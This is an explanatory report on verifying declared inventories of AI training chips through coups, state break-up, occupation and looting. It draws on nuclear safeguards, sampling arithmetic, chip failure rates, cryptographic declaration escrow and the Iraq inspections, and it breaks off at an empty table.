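# Whether declared inventories of advanced chips and training hardware can be verified through a change of regime

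## What a declared inventory is and what a change of regime does to it

A declared inventory is a list of controlled items, with their quantities and locations, that a state or company gives to a verifier and updates periodically. Nuclear inspectors have worked from such lists for more than fifty years. Some proposed AI agreements would extend the method to accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It is unclear whether an outsider could still check such a list after the government behind it had fallen. No one has yet reported a chip inventory going through a coup, a war or the break-up of a state, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of inventory that have, and from what engineers know about counting and tracing chips.

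AI needs data, algorithms and hardware, and Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that hardware is the easiest of these to control because it is a physical asset. An agreement that capped the size of training runs would therefore depend on knowing where the advanced chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if nearly all the chips are accounted for, and their owners can show that the chips are being used for something permitted, too few remain for a forbidden run. This reasoning no longer holds once an unknown number of chips is unaccounted for.

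Counting chips is easier than checking what they compute. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified with present means, but probably could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if they had access. Both tasks require the state's participation. Satellites and intelligence services can work without consent, but they show only the broad outline of what a country is doing. For more detailed checks, a government has to try to prove that it complies, and the other side examines the proof. A change of regime removes or replaces that government.

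### Training hardware beside uranium

Training hardware includes accelerators, the servers that supply them with power, memory and ordinary processors, and the fast networking that joins servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model. A declaration could list all of this, but servers and cables have many other uses, so the accelerator is the item worth counting. To define which chips qualify, Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls: total performance, performance density, and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres. Networking still affects what a given stock of chips can do, and a list of chips alone would not show this. Among other measures, they propose throttling the links out of a small group of chips, 128 for example, so that the group can answer users' queries but cannot usefully join a large training run.

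Uranium and plutonium are harder to count than chips. Much of the material is powder, gas or solution, so inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement carries some error. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, expects an error of one per cent (*Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA, 2022). If 800 kilograms of plutonium pass through such a plant between two stocktakings, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms, which is also the amount from which the agency assumes someone could make a bomb. For discrete items such as fuel assemblies, the agency expects the records to match the physical count exactly, and it investigates any difference. The same rule would suit accelerators, which can also be counted individually. Manufacturers also number their products, so an inspector can check that the eight accelerators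 in a rack are the same eight as last year.

In other respects chips are harder to verify than nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a swab. A stolen accelerator has no such signature, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost chips to be hard to find because from a distance they look like other computers. Misuse also leaves a chip intact. Plutonium put into a weapon is missing from the store, but an accelerator used for three months on a forbidden training run can be back in its rack before the inspectors arrive, so even a perfect count would not detect the misuse.

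Missing chips also matter for less time than missing uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a missing kilogram stays a problem indefinitely. Accelerators lose their value as faster ones appear, and operators commonly write off their servers over five or six years. A verifier who returns after four or five years may therefore hold a baseline for equipment that the owners have mostly replaced.

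Unlike nuclear material, which governments own or tightly license, most accelerators belong to companies, which often rent them to users in other countries. The people who know where the chips are may therefore work for a firm with its headquarters abroad. This could help after a collapse, because purchase records and serial numbers would survive in an office outside the country.

### The inventory cycle

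An inventory regime is a repeating cycle that starts with a declaration, and the nuclear version is the best documented. Under the standard agreement, a state must report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Inspectors then compare the list with the stock, and this first verified count becomes the baseline for measuring later changes. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar system for chips. States would report the data centres that house accelerators, identify and count the chips there, and keep a registry, while inspectors would visit and check a random sample. They expected the baseline to be the hard part because, in 2024, millions of relevant chips were already in use and, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. New cutting-edge chips, by contrast, came from fewer than twenty fabrication plants.

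Inspectors cannot stay on site permanently, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but it cannot prevent theft. Inspectors must check the container and the fastening as well as the seal before relying on it. Some seals are simple loops with unique markings; others log each opening electronically and can report remotely. According to the IAEA, these devices spare inspectors from remeasuring stock that has not changed and help to ensure that nobody presents the same item twice during a count. For data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and perimeter controls wherever someone could move chips and do useful work with them between visits.

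The owner keeps the list current. In the nuclear system, the state reports each arrival and departure within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. The forms have a code for theft and accidental loss, and the state must file a special report if a loss exceeds set limits or if something unexpectedly disturbs the seals or cameras. These reports all depend on an official who is still at work and willing to file them.

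At intervals comes the recount. The inspector takes the last verified count *B*, adds arrivals *X*, subtracts departures *Y*, and compares the result with what is physically there, *E*:

unaccounted for = (*B* + *X* − *Y*) − *E*

The agency investigates differences, most of which have ordinary explanations, such as clerical errors. If nobody can explain a difference, the agency may conclude that material is missing. Its list of possible anomalies also includes denial of access and the inability to reach a safeguards objective in a state "regardless of the reason". The last entry is useful in a civil war because the agency can record, without accusing anyone, that it no longer knows what the state holds.

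Suppose a state declares 1,000 accelerators, 600 in a commercial data centre and 400 at a university. Inspectors find 600 and 400, with the right serial numbers. The declaration has *correctness*, meaning that the listed items exist and match their stated locations and descriptions. Now suppose that an army laboratory holds another 200 undeclared accelerators. The declaration is still correct, but it lacks *completeness*, and counting at the two declared sites cannot reveal the other 200. Over the next year, 100 accelerators arrive at the declared sites and 40 are scrapped, so the records should list 1,060. A recount finds 1,052, and the inspectors begin to investigate the discrepancy of eight.

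*Continuity of knowledge* is the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that connects one count to the next. If the power fails in this imaginary state and the cameras are off for three months, the inspectors can still count 1,052 accelerators afterwards, but they can no longer tell where those chips were in the meantime or whether the 40 were really scrapped. The remedy is *re-baselining*, a new verified count to start from. The IAEA may similarly use interim inspections to re-establish an inventory. A new baseline restores correctness from the day of the count, but it cannot recover the missing three months of records. It also does little for completeness, because the verifier does not know what entered the country during the gap.

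Until the early 1990s, the agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and did little to check whether declarations were complete. It then found undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted full inspection, began reforms in 1993, and obtained a model agreement on wider access in 1997. The agency has also come to rely more on continuity of knowledge. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper from Purdue University and two US national laboratories, argues that the spread of nuclear facilities to new countries will force the agency to rely on it even more. This saves inspectors' time, but a verifier that depends more on an unbroken record also loses more when the record breaks.

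### Five events under one name

The nuclear safeguards system divides the work of accounting for nuclear material among three parties. Operators keep the records and count the stock. A national authority gathers their figures, reports them, and arranges access for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the work of both. "Change of regime" covers at least five kinds of event, which damage these three parts of the system to different degrees.

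The mildest change of regime is a new government in the same state, after a coup or revolution that leaves the ministries intact. The office that declared the inventory survives, with different people in it. The custodians mostly keep their jobs, and the chips stay in their racks. Records survive too, unless departing officials destroy or take them. Inspectors tend to lose access for a while, since somebody must issue visas and confirm that the old arrangements hold. The new ministers may be keen to expose what their predecessors hid, but they may also find that they do not know what they have inherited.

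When a state breaks up, the state that made the declaration no longer exists, and several successors each hold part of the stock. Technicians stay in their jobs but report to a different government. The central ledger ends up in one of the new states, leaving the others with equipment but no records. The verifier has to arrange access with each successor, and transfers between them that used to be domestic become exports. However, the new declarations should add up to the old one, and the verifier can check whether they do.

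When rival governments claim the same country, each may declare its own inventory and dispute the other's. Custodians obey whoever controls their district, and one government may hold the records while the other holds the chips. An inspector may need a visa from one and safe passage from the other. Equipment can cross the front line in either direction, and each side has reason to blame the other for whatever is missing.

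Under occupation the lawful government still exists and owes the declaration, but it cannot check the items. It may have good records up to the day the foreign army arrived and nothing after that. The custodians have fled or take orders from the occupier, who also controls access to the site. Inspectors who travel under the occupier's escort may seem to accept its claim to the territory. The occupier can also ship the accelerators home, where they would be lost among a much larger stock of the same models.

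Looting without effective authority is the worst of the five cases for nearly every part of the system. Nobody is left to declare anything. Guards leave their posts, and fire or theft can take the records along with the equipment. No official remains to refuse access or make it safe. The items also scatter, because one person can carry several accelerator cards. A looter has little use for them without a server, power and cooling, but a buyer abroad may have what is needed to run them.

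One country can pass through several of these in a few years, and the order matters. If looting comes first, the new government inherits a list that is already wrong.

### What the law preserves

International law treats a state as continuing when its government changes. The usual authority is the Tinoco case, an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica published by the United Nations as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's Secretary of War, seized power in January 1917 and left the country in August 1919. In August 1920 the restored government annulled his administration's contracts with private parties. Britain objected on behalf of a bank holding Tinoco-era banknotes and a company with an oil concession. The sole arbitrator, William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, adopted the general rule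 that a state remains bound by the commitments of its former governments. He also quoted with approval a jurist who applied the rule to treaties made by a government in actual control, however irregular its origin.

The case concerned money and oil, so its support for treaty duties is indirect. Britain also lost the bank's claim despite the rule. According to the case note in the *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases*, Taft found the banking transactions "full of irregularities" and held that Costa Rica had committed no international wrong by annulling them. The decree authorising the disputed notes was issued in July 1919, weeks before Tinoco left. By analogy, a successor government would have an argument against a hurried sale of state-owned accelerators in a regime's last month, and the verifier might then face two claimants to the same chips.

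The break-up of a state is a separate legal problem because the state itself has changed. The 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties says that when parts of a state separate, treaties that covered the whole territory remain in force for each successor, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuity would defeat the treaty's purpose. It does not bind former colonies to the earlier treaties, and it does not address the effects of military occupation. Few states have joined the convention, which came into force only in 1996, so much depends on what the successors negotiate. Even if a treaty clearly remained in force, someone would still have to divide a ceiling of, say, 100,000 accelerators among the successors.

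A legal duty that survives a change of regime binds the state, but access depends on particular people: an official who answers letters, a manager with the keys, a commander who lets the car through. A government in full control can also refuse access and remain in breach. Legal remedies are slow relative to how fast this hardware ages. Taft gave his award in October 1923, four years after Costa Rica's revolutionary government fell in September 1919, and four years is most of the working life of an accelerator.

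The law is weakest where two parties claim to be the government. Taft's test was whether Tinoco had really established himself, with everyone in his reach accepting his control and no opposing force claiming to govern in his place. Rival governments fail that test by definition. Recognition by other states then carries more weight, and Taft read earlier Mexican arbitrations this way, stressing the importance of the United States' recognition of Benito Juárez rather than his opponent. But states may refuse to recognise a government that is in control. Tinoco ran the whole of Costa Rica and twenty governments recognised his, but the United States, Britain, France and Italy did not. As a result, Costa Rica was absent from the signing of the Treaty of Versailles, although Tinoco had declared war on Germany.

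A chip verifier whose member states disagreed in this way could accept declarations from the recognised government, but that government might be in exile with no access to the data centres. It could instead deal with whoever controlled the data centres, but some members might then reject the count because of who had signed it. A technical arrangement that expressly leaves recognition aside can get inspectors inside, provided that the people in control want them there.

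## The arithmetic of counting: samples, losses and gaps in inspection

At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, a recount almost never balances exactly, even if nobody has taken anything. The difference, called *material unaccounted for*, is opening stock plus receipts, minus removals and closing stock. Each of these four figures has its own measurement error, and independent errors combine by their squares. If each figure has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, the balance has one of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 kilograms, so a shortfall of 5 kilograms is weak evidence that anything was taken. The size of the error depends on the process. The IAEA expects 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant but 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

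Inspectors must therefore decide how large a shortfall justifies an alarm. The agency generally keeps the chance of a false alarm low, for example at 1 per cent. For the plutonium plant described earlier, with its standard deviation of 8 kilograms, a 1 per cent chance puts the threshold at nearly 19 kilograms. If an insider took 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, the alarm would go off only about 9 per cent of the time. The insider would not have to falsify any records, because the loss would be well within the measurement error.

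Inspectors can count accelerators exactly, so nobody can pass off a theft as measurement error. To hide one, somebody has to present a dummy as a real chip, record a working chip as scrapped, or leave a chip off the declared inventory from the start.

### Dummies, false scrapping and omissions

US prosecutors allege that smugglers have already used dummy servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers illegally to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their guides' credentials, examine the stickers for tampering,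 and make sure the equipment runs.

False scrapping is harder to catch because the equipment is supposed to be gone. Scrapping counts as a removal, so if a manager sells 1,000 accelerators and writes them off as burnt out, the balance still comes to zero. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. The IAEA calls entries such as discards and transfers to waste "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for material unaccounted for), because if nobody verifies them, an operator can use them to bring the balance to any figure they want. Its rules for discards require the operator to measure or estimate the material first and to leave it unfit for further nuclear use. An equivalent rule for chips would require owners to keep each dead board until an inspector had seen it.

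Chips left out of a declaration never enter the balance. Even a government with good trade records may not know the current stock. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export filings record cumulative shipments, so they count additions to the stock but not removals. US rules require inventory logs and half-yearly reports only from a special class of approved data centres.

A thief can also take the chips and leave the records alone. The records will still balance, so the loss is discovered only when someone checks the racks. With 100,000 accelerators spread over many buildings, inspectors can't check every one, so they need to know how many checks are enough.

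### How many chips to check

Let *N* be the number of accelerators on the declaration, *D* the number missing, and *n* the number that an inspector picks at random to check. Each missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being picked, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *D* escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself *D* times. The inspector sets this equal to β, the accepted chance of overlooking the shortfall, and solves for *n*:

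(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D* = β, so *n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

This is the IAEA's standard formula. It is slightly inaccurate because it treats the *D* escapes as independent, although an inspector will not draw the same chip twice. Krieger and Burr compared it with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* and found that it gives at most three checks too many in any case relevant to nuclear inspection.

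For a declaration of 100,000 accelerators, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Accelerators missing | Checks for a 5% chance of missing the shortfall | Checks for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 100 | 2,951 | 4,501 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 36,904 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

Inspectors can detect a large theft with a small sample. A team could check 299 accelerators in a few days, if they were in a few buildings, and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 missing chips. Detecting a shortfall one-tenth the size with the same confidence takes almost ten times as many checks, and to be 95 per cent sure of finding a single missing chip, an inspector has to check 95 per cent of the stock.

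The verifier therefore has to decide in advance how many missing chips would matter. Nuclear inspectors calculate the equivalent number by dividing the amount of material needed for a bomb by the average amount in each item. Chips have no such physical threshold, because the number needed for a dangerous training run depends on chip speed and software efficiency. Scher and Thiergart worry that several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips could work together on a large run. If the threshold is 5,000 missing chips, 60 checks are enough. If diverters could collect 500 chips from each of ten countries, each country would need about ten times as many checks.

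If all 299 sampled accelerators are in place, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 are missing. But a shortfall of 300 would still pass the same test about 41 per cent of the time.

### What the formula takes for granted

The selection has to be random, and the inspector must be able to reach every accelerator selected. Both conditions are doubtful after a change of regime. A new manager may have keys to only some of the halls, or may steer visitors towards those in good order. If 20,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are behind a front line, the sample covers only the other 80,000, and checking more of those will reveal nothing about the 20,000.

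Each check must also give the right answer. Suppose that dummies have replaced the 1,000 missing chips and that a hurried inspector recognises a dummy only half the time. The chance of overlooking the theft with 299 checks then rises from 5 to about 22 per cent, and the inspector needs roughly twice as many checks to bring it back to 5. If the dummies pass every time, even checking all 100,000 items would not reveal the theft. Switching the equipment on and reading its identity electronically is more reliable than reading stickers, but it requires electricity and somebody who knows the passwords.

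The chips have to stay in place during the count, since a truck could otherwise move them from a hall inspectors have already counted to one they have yet to visit. Serial numbers help catch this, because the same number should not appear twice.

The sample size also depends on whether inspectors select chips or servers. Accelerators often come eight to a server, so inspectors may prefer to draw servers and open them. If thieves took 125 complete servers out of 12,500, inspectors would need to visit about 296 server positions for the same 95 per cent confidence, accounting for almost 2,400 chips instead of the 299 needed when drawing chips individually. If the thieves instead took one accelerator from each of 1,000 servers, opening about 37 servers would be enough. The second kind of theft is easy to overlook from outside because the server is still in place and powered on.

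Even when every assumption holds, sampling tests only the declaration's correctness, because a chip missing from the list cannot be selected. To test completeness and estimate the number of undeclared chips, inspectors need evidence from outside the declaration, such as a manufacturer's sales records, a building's power supply, or findings from a surprise visit to an undeclared hall.

### Eighteen months without inspectors

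Suppose inspectors verify a baseline of 100,000 accelerators, a coup follows, and they cannot return for 18 months. Chips fail, so how many of the original 100,000 should they expect to have changed?

A low estimate comes from Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois, with a reported replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year for 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators. At that rate, 675 of 100,000 accelerators would need replacing during an 18-month gap (100,000 × 0.0045 × 1.5). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same machine, gives similar figures. Six of 848 chips had serious memory errors in 855 days, or about 0.3 per cent a year. Most of these errors occurred during the testing phase, and the engineers probably replaced the affected chips.

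If the failure rate were known to be 0.45 per cent and chips failed independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 50 either way, so an inspector could treat 750 losses as suspicious. But the rate is far from certain, as a comparison with other machines shows.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a year of records for 128 second-hand V100 accelerators, an older Nvidia model. Its annual device failure rate of 6.25 per cent counts eight replacements: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one accelerator. That one accelerator is 0.8 per cent of the 128, but a single failure is too few to establish a rate, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 4 per cent.

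A much larger sample comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' memory. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. This is a credible upper figure for heavily used modern chips. It overstates permanent losses because some chips will have recovered after a restart and others may have failed more than once.

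Older hardware has failed even faster. The 18,688 accelerators in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lasted about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a failure rate of about 30 per cent a year from that figure.

| Machine | What the rate covers | Rate per year | Expected in 18 months, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | accelerators replaced | 0.45% | 675 |
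| 128 second-hand V100s | accelerators replaced | 0.8% | about 1,200 |
| Meta's H100 cluster | interruptions traced to accelerators or their memory | about 9% | about 13,600 |
| Titan | accelerators failed | about 30% | about 45,000 |

The Titan figure applies only if someone replaces each chip that fails. If nobody does, as is likely under sanctions, the total number of failures is closer to 36,000, because each chip can fail only once.

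Titan's failures were also clustered in time. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025), which uses the machine's equipment histories, excludes several years of data because system-wide defects led to mass replacements. Chips can fail together because they share a manufacturing defect or a cooling system. A neglected air-conditioning plant could destroy thousands of accelerators in a week, and an honest new government would then have to report losses that an average failure rate wouldn't predict. The same paper notes gaps in Titan's early inventory records. It seems unfair to expect an unbroken list of accelerators from a ministry that has just been through a coup when a US national laboratory in peacetime couldn't keep one.

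The uncertainty makes theft easy to hide. Suppose the true number of failures is 675, and officials sell another 1,000 accelerators and record them as burnt out. The apparent failure rate rises to 1.1 per cent a year, which would not look suspicious. They could report 5,000 losses and the rate would still be 3.3 per cent, well below that of Meta's cluster. A government that really had lost 5,000 accelerators to heat and dust would file the same report, so inspectors could not tell the two cases apart from the total alone.

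### Replaced, failed and missing

"Failure" covers several cases that look different to an inspector. When an owner replaces a failed chip, the total stays the same but the serial number changes. The balance should show one removal and one arrival, with records for both. A failed chip may also still be in its rack or on a shelf, with the right serial number. It belongs in the count even though it no longer works. A chip is missing only if inspectors can find neither the chip nor evidence of its disposal.

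Error logs are a poor guide to which of these has happened. In the study by Cui and colleagues, Delta recorded 63,253 accelerator errors, but a single faulty chip produced 99 per cent of the most common type. Most errors disappear after a reset. Each group of accelerators in the study was also unavailable about 0.5 per cent of the time, so if inspectors polled 100,000 accelerators over a network, roughly 500 might not respond on an ordinary day even though they were still in their racks.

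War and sanctions make failed chips more common and harder to document. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI infrastructure, many of which needed repair by the vendor. The figure includes equipment other than accelerators. The dependence on vendors matters because a vendor's repair centre keeps its own record of each serial number it receives, which a new regime cannot reach. Once sanctions stop the shipments, the centre has nothing new to record, and local engineers have to strip some machines for parts to keep others running. An accelerator may end up in a different server in a different building, with no record of the move.

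Innocent replacements also spoil the sampling test. Before the gap, one wrong serial number among 299 was evidence of a problem. With 675 unrecorded replacements in the stock, an inspector should expect two wrong numbers in a sample of that size even if nobody has stolen anything. The inspector now has to estimate how many numbers are wrong and judge whether that is more than innocent replacements would explain. Suppose that 1,000 more accelerators have been stolen, and that the inspector knows the true failure rate. Checking 1,000 accelerators and raising an alarm at 12 or more wrong numbers would catch the theft about nine times in ten, with a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate could be anywhere between 0.45 and 9 per cent, no threshold would reliably catch the theft while keeping false alarms rare.

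If the owner has kept the dead boards, the inspector can settle most of this by matching them to the old list, and the failure rate no longer matters. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to have owners return randomly chosen chips at short notice would test the same thing. The boards are worth checking carefully, though, because a dead accelerator is genuine hardware, and with a new sticker it can stand in for a working chip that somebody has sold.

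### A sealed copy of the declaration

All these comparisons require the old list. An outgoing government might destroy it, and a new one might edit it to cover its own thefts. The simple safeguard is to give the verifier a full copy, but governments may refuse because an enemy could use a detailed list of sites to choose targets.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a method for a possible agreement with North Korea. The state commits to a complete declaration on the first day but reveals it one piece at a time. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two different files that produce the same string.

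The state begins by writing an entry for each site. The entry contains a random number of the state's own, which prevents outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guess. It also contains a random number from an outside party, to prove that the state did not prepare the entry before receiving it. Then come the type of site, its coordinates and its status, followed by a hash of a second, more detailed message with the quantities held there. The state hashes the whole entry:

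entry hash = hash(state's number, outsider's number, site details, hash of quantities)

Next it arranges the entry hashes in a row, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left:

parent = hash(left child, right child)

The state publishes the root and keeps everything else private. Changing any entry would alter every hash above it, including the root. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korean diplomats could bring a cryptographic commitment to their entire programme on a piece of paper.

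To open one entry, the state hands over the entry's text, its random numbers, and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks the result against the published root. The other entries remain secret. For a list of 100,000 accelerators with one entry each, the tree would have 17 levels, and the 17 neighbouring hashes would total about half a kilobyte. The verifier could therefore draw 299 entries at random, have the state open only those, and send inspectors to look for the chips. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes using public random-number generators to choose which missile silos a state should reveal. The same method would help in a divided country, where each faction may suspect that the inspectors chose sites to suit the other.

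The design also lets the verifier partly test whether the declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give every point an entry, even where there is nothing to declare. If the verifier suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and the state has to prove whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, a special inspection follows. The verifier still needs a reason to suspect that particular place.

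### What survives a coup

A new government cannot alter the published root, because copies exist abroad. If the files survive too, the new government can open them and prove what its predecessor declared. It cannot then claim to have inherited 80,000 accelerators when the list had 100,000. The files also give it some protection. If an army laboratory was missing from the old declaration, it can show that the concealment began before it took power.

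A single commitment to a changing inventory soon goes out of date. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign a new one at regular intervals and include a hash of the previous one, which links each commitment to all the earlier ones. With monthly commitments, the last baseline before a coup would be at most a month old. If two rival governments both had the signing key, each could issue the next commitment, but anyone could see that the chain had split and when.

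Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply the idea to individual items. Each warhead gets a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever somebody moves, inspects or dismantles it. Each update includes a proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules, without revealing anything else about the warhead. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A similar passport for accelerators would prevent a new government from hiding a theft behind a backdated scrapping record, because it could not add a record to a month whose commitment was already public. It could still enter a false scrapping under the current date, and updates would stop if the officials who make them had fled.

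Losing the secret files is much more serious, because the root is useless without the random numbers they contain. Nobody could turn the root back into a list, or match even a genuine paper copy of the declaration to it, since the paper lacks the numbers that went into the hashes. A fire in one ministry or a departing official with a grudge could destroy the files. The state could leave a copy of the numbers with a neutral bank, or divide a copy among several embassies so that no single holder could open the list. Either way, it would have to act before the crisis and trust somebody abroad with information it wanted to keep at home.

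Commitments also preserve false declarations. If a government declares 1,000 accelerators that it has already sold, or omits 200 that it wants to hide, the hashes will still prove that it made that declaration, just as they would for an accurate list. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system depends on accurate data. They expect the US and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because each country needs to know where its warheads are, and because a second, false set of records is risky to maintain. The argument is weaker for accelerators. A company that mislays a few hundred loses money but doesn't risk a stolen nuclear weapon, so it has less reason to keep its list accurate before committing to it.

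## Iraq: tagged equipment before and after the fall of the government in 2003

Iraq is the best-documented case of a government that fell after inspectors had verified its inventory. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in resolution 687 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Much of the equipment behind these programmes could also make vaccines, pesticides or permitted short-range missiles, so the Council approved a plan in resolution 715 for inspectors to continue monitoring the dual-use equipment that Iraq kept. The IAEA covered nuclear sites. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) covered everything else until December 1999, when the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

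The monitored items are a fair comparison for accelerators. Like accelerators, machine tools, fermenters and rocket engines are discrete objects that an inspector can tag, and they have lawful uses and resale value. However, most of the monitored items were much larger than a chip, so their removal was easier to see.

### How the inventory worked

Iraq had to declare its dual-use equipment and report changes at the monitored sites every six months. The first declarations arrived in mid-January 1994, and UNSCOM set out the next steps in a United Nations (1994) progress report. Its staff corrected Iraq's lists using their own visits and other sources. They then carried out a baseline inspection at each site, wrote a monitoring protocol for it, and installed tags, seals and sensors. In 1995 they added a remote system with 30 cameras at seven suspected weapons plants and 23 air samplers at 15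 chemical sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, later told RFE/RL that inspectors had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment.

In 1996, UN Security Council Resolution 1051 also required both Iraq and the other country to notify the inspectors whenever a listed item crossed Iraq's border. If only the seller reported a shipment, the inspectors would know that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. The Council intended this monitoring to continue after the existing UN sanctions on Iraq's imports ended.

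By then, purchase records had exposed one of Iraq's largest omissions. In 1991 Iraq declared a single biological research site and said that Al Hakam was a civilian plant. Inspectors visited Al Hakam from September 1991 and were suspicious of it, but their samples tested negative. They later learned that Iraq had imported large, unexplained quantities of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents at Al Hakam.

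The trade mechanism had a mixed record. UNMOVIC (2006) said it provided "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods to forbidden work. But according to UNMOVIC's *Seventeenth quarterly report* (2004), Iraq bought missile parts abroad between 1999 and 2002 through state trading companies, private firms and chains of middlemen. The purchases included at least 380 engines for the SA-2, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. In several cases Iraq declared imported goods as local purchases. Much of the evidence came from about 12,000 pages of purchasing records that inspectors found on computers in Iraq. The mechanism depended on notifications that the sellers in these deals had no wish to send.

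### A faulty baseline and a four-year gap

UNSCOM had warned the United Nations (1994) that any error in the account of Iraq's past programmes would carry over into the monitoring, because inspectors might not know everything they should watch. The account did turn out to contain a large error. Inspectors received a large cache of documents on the weapons programmes after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left Iraq in August 1995. UNSCOM (1999) conceded that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years, and said it had withdrawn its earlier favourable findings because it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value when making them.

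Before the inspectors first arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It did not declare them, and it moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. UNMOVIC later reported that while inspectors were present, Iraq kept to technical limits it had never formally accepted, such as a maximum diameter of 600 millimetres for liquid-fuelled missiles. After they left, Iraq developed the Al Samoud-2, a missile that used SA-2 engines and exceeded the permitted range. UNMOVIC considered the inspectors' absence a crucial factor in the missile's development, along with Iraq's access to foreign parts and its experience from earlier projects.

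Re-establishing the baseline took several months. In October 2002 Iraq handed over four years of overdue declarations. Inspectors went back to every site they had known before 1998, worked out what each building was for and what it contained, and checked the old tags. By late February 2003 they had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to the UNMOVIC report that the Acronym Institute reproduced. They had inspected 411 sites by the time they withdrew in March.

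UNMOVIC was lucky that its verified list of equipment was less than five months old when the government fell. If Saddam Hussein had lost power in the summer of 2002, the most recent list would have dated from 1998, before most of the Al Samoud-2 programme.

### Counting from above

The IAEA stopped its weapons inspections in Iraq on 17 March 2003, days before the US-led invasion. Afterwards the US government barred the UN teams and sent its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contaminated Scrap Missing From Iraq*. The IAEA maintained that, despite the change of regime, Iraq still had to report changes every six months, and that Iraq and its trading partners still had to notify it of imports and exports. In October 2004 the IAEA (2004) told the Security Council that it had received no such report from any state since March 2003. Even countries with stable governments sent nothing, perhaps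 because their customs officers did not recognize monitored equipment in loads of scrap.

UNMOVIC's analysts compared commercial satellite images with their records of each site. By February 2005 they had examined 353 of the 411 sites and found about 90 stripped or razed, according to UNMOVIC's *Twentieth quarterly report* (2005). Three months later, UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) put the count at 109 out of 378. All the monitored equipment had gone from 52 of these sites and some of it from another 44. At the remaining 13, only items stored in the open had disappeared.

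A satellite can photograph a missing roof, but it cannot identify the machines that stood underneath. The analysts took that from the old inventory. If a building had gone and the records placed ten mixers inside it, they could count ten mixers as removed. About 7,900 monitored items had been at the 109 sites. For the most significant kinds of equipment, UNMOVIC also compared the number removed with the number on record for the whole of Iraq:

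| Type of equipment | On record in Iraq | Removed from the 109 sites | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
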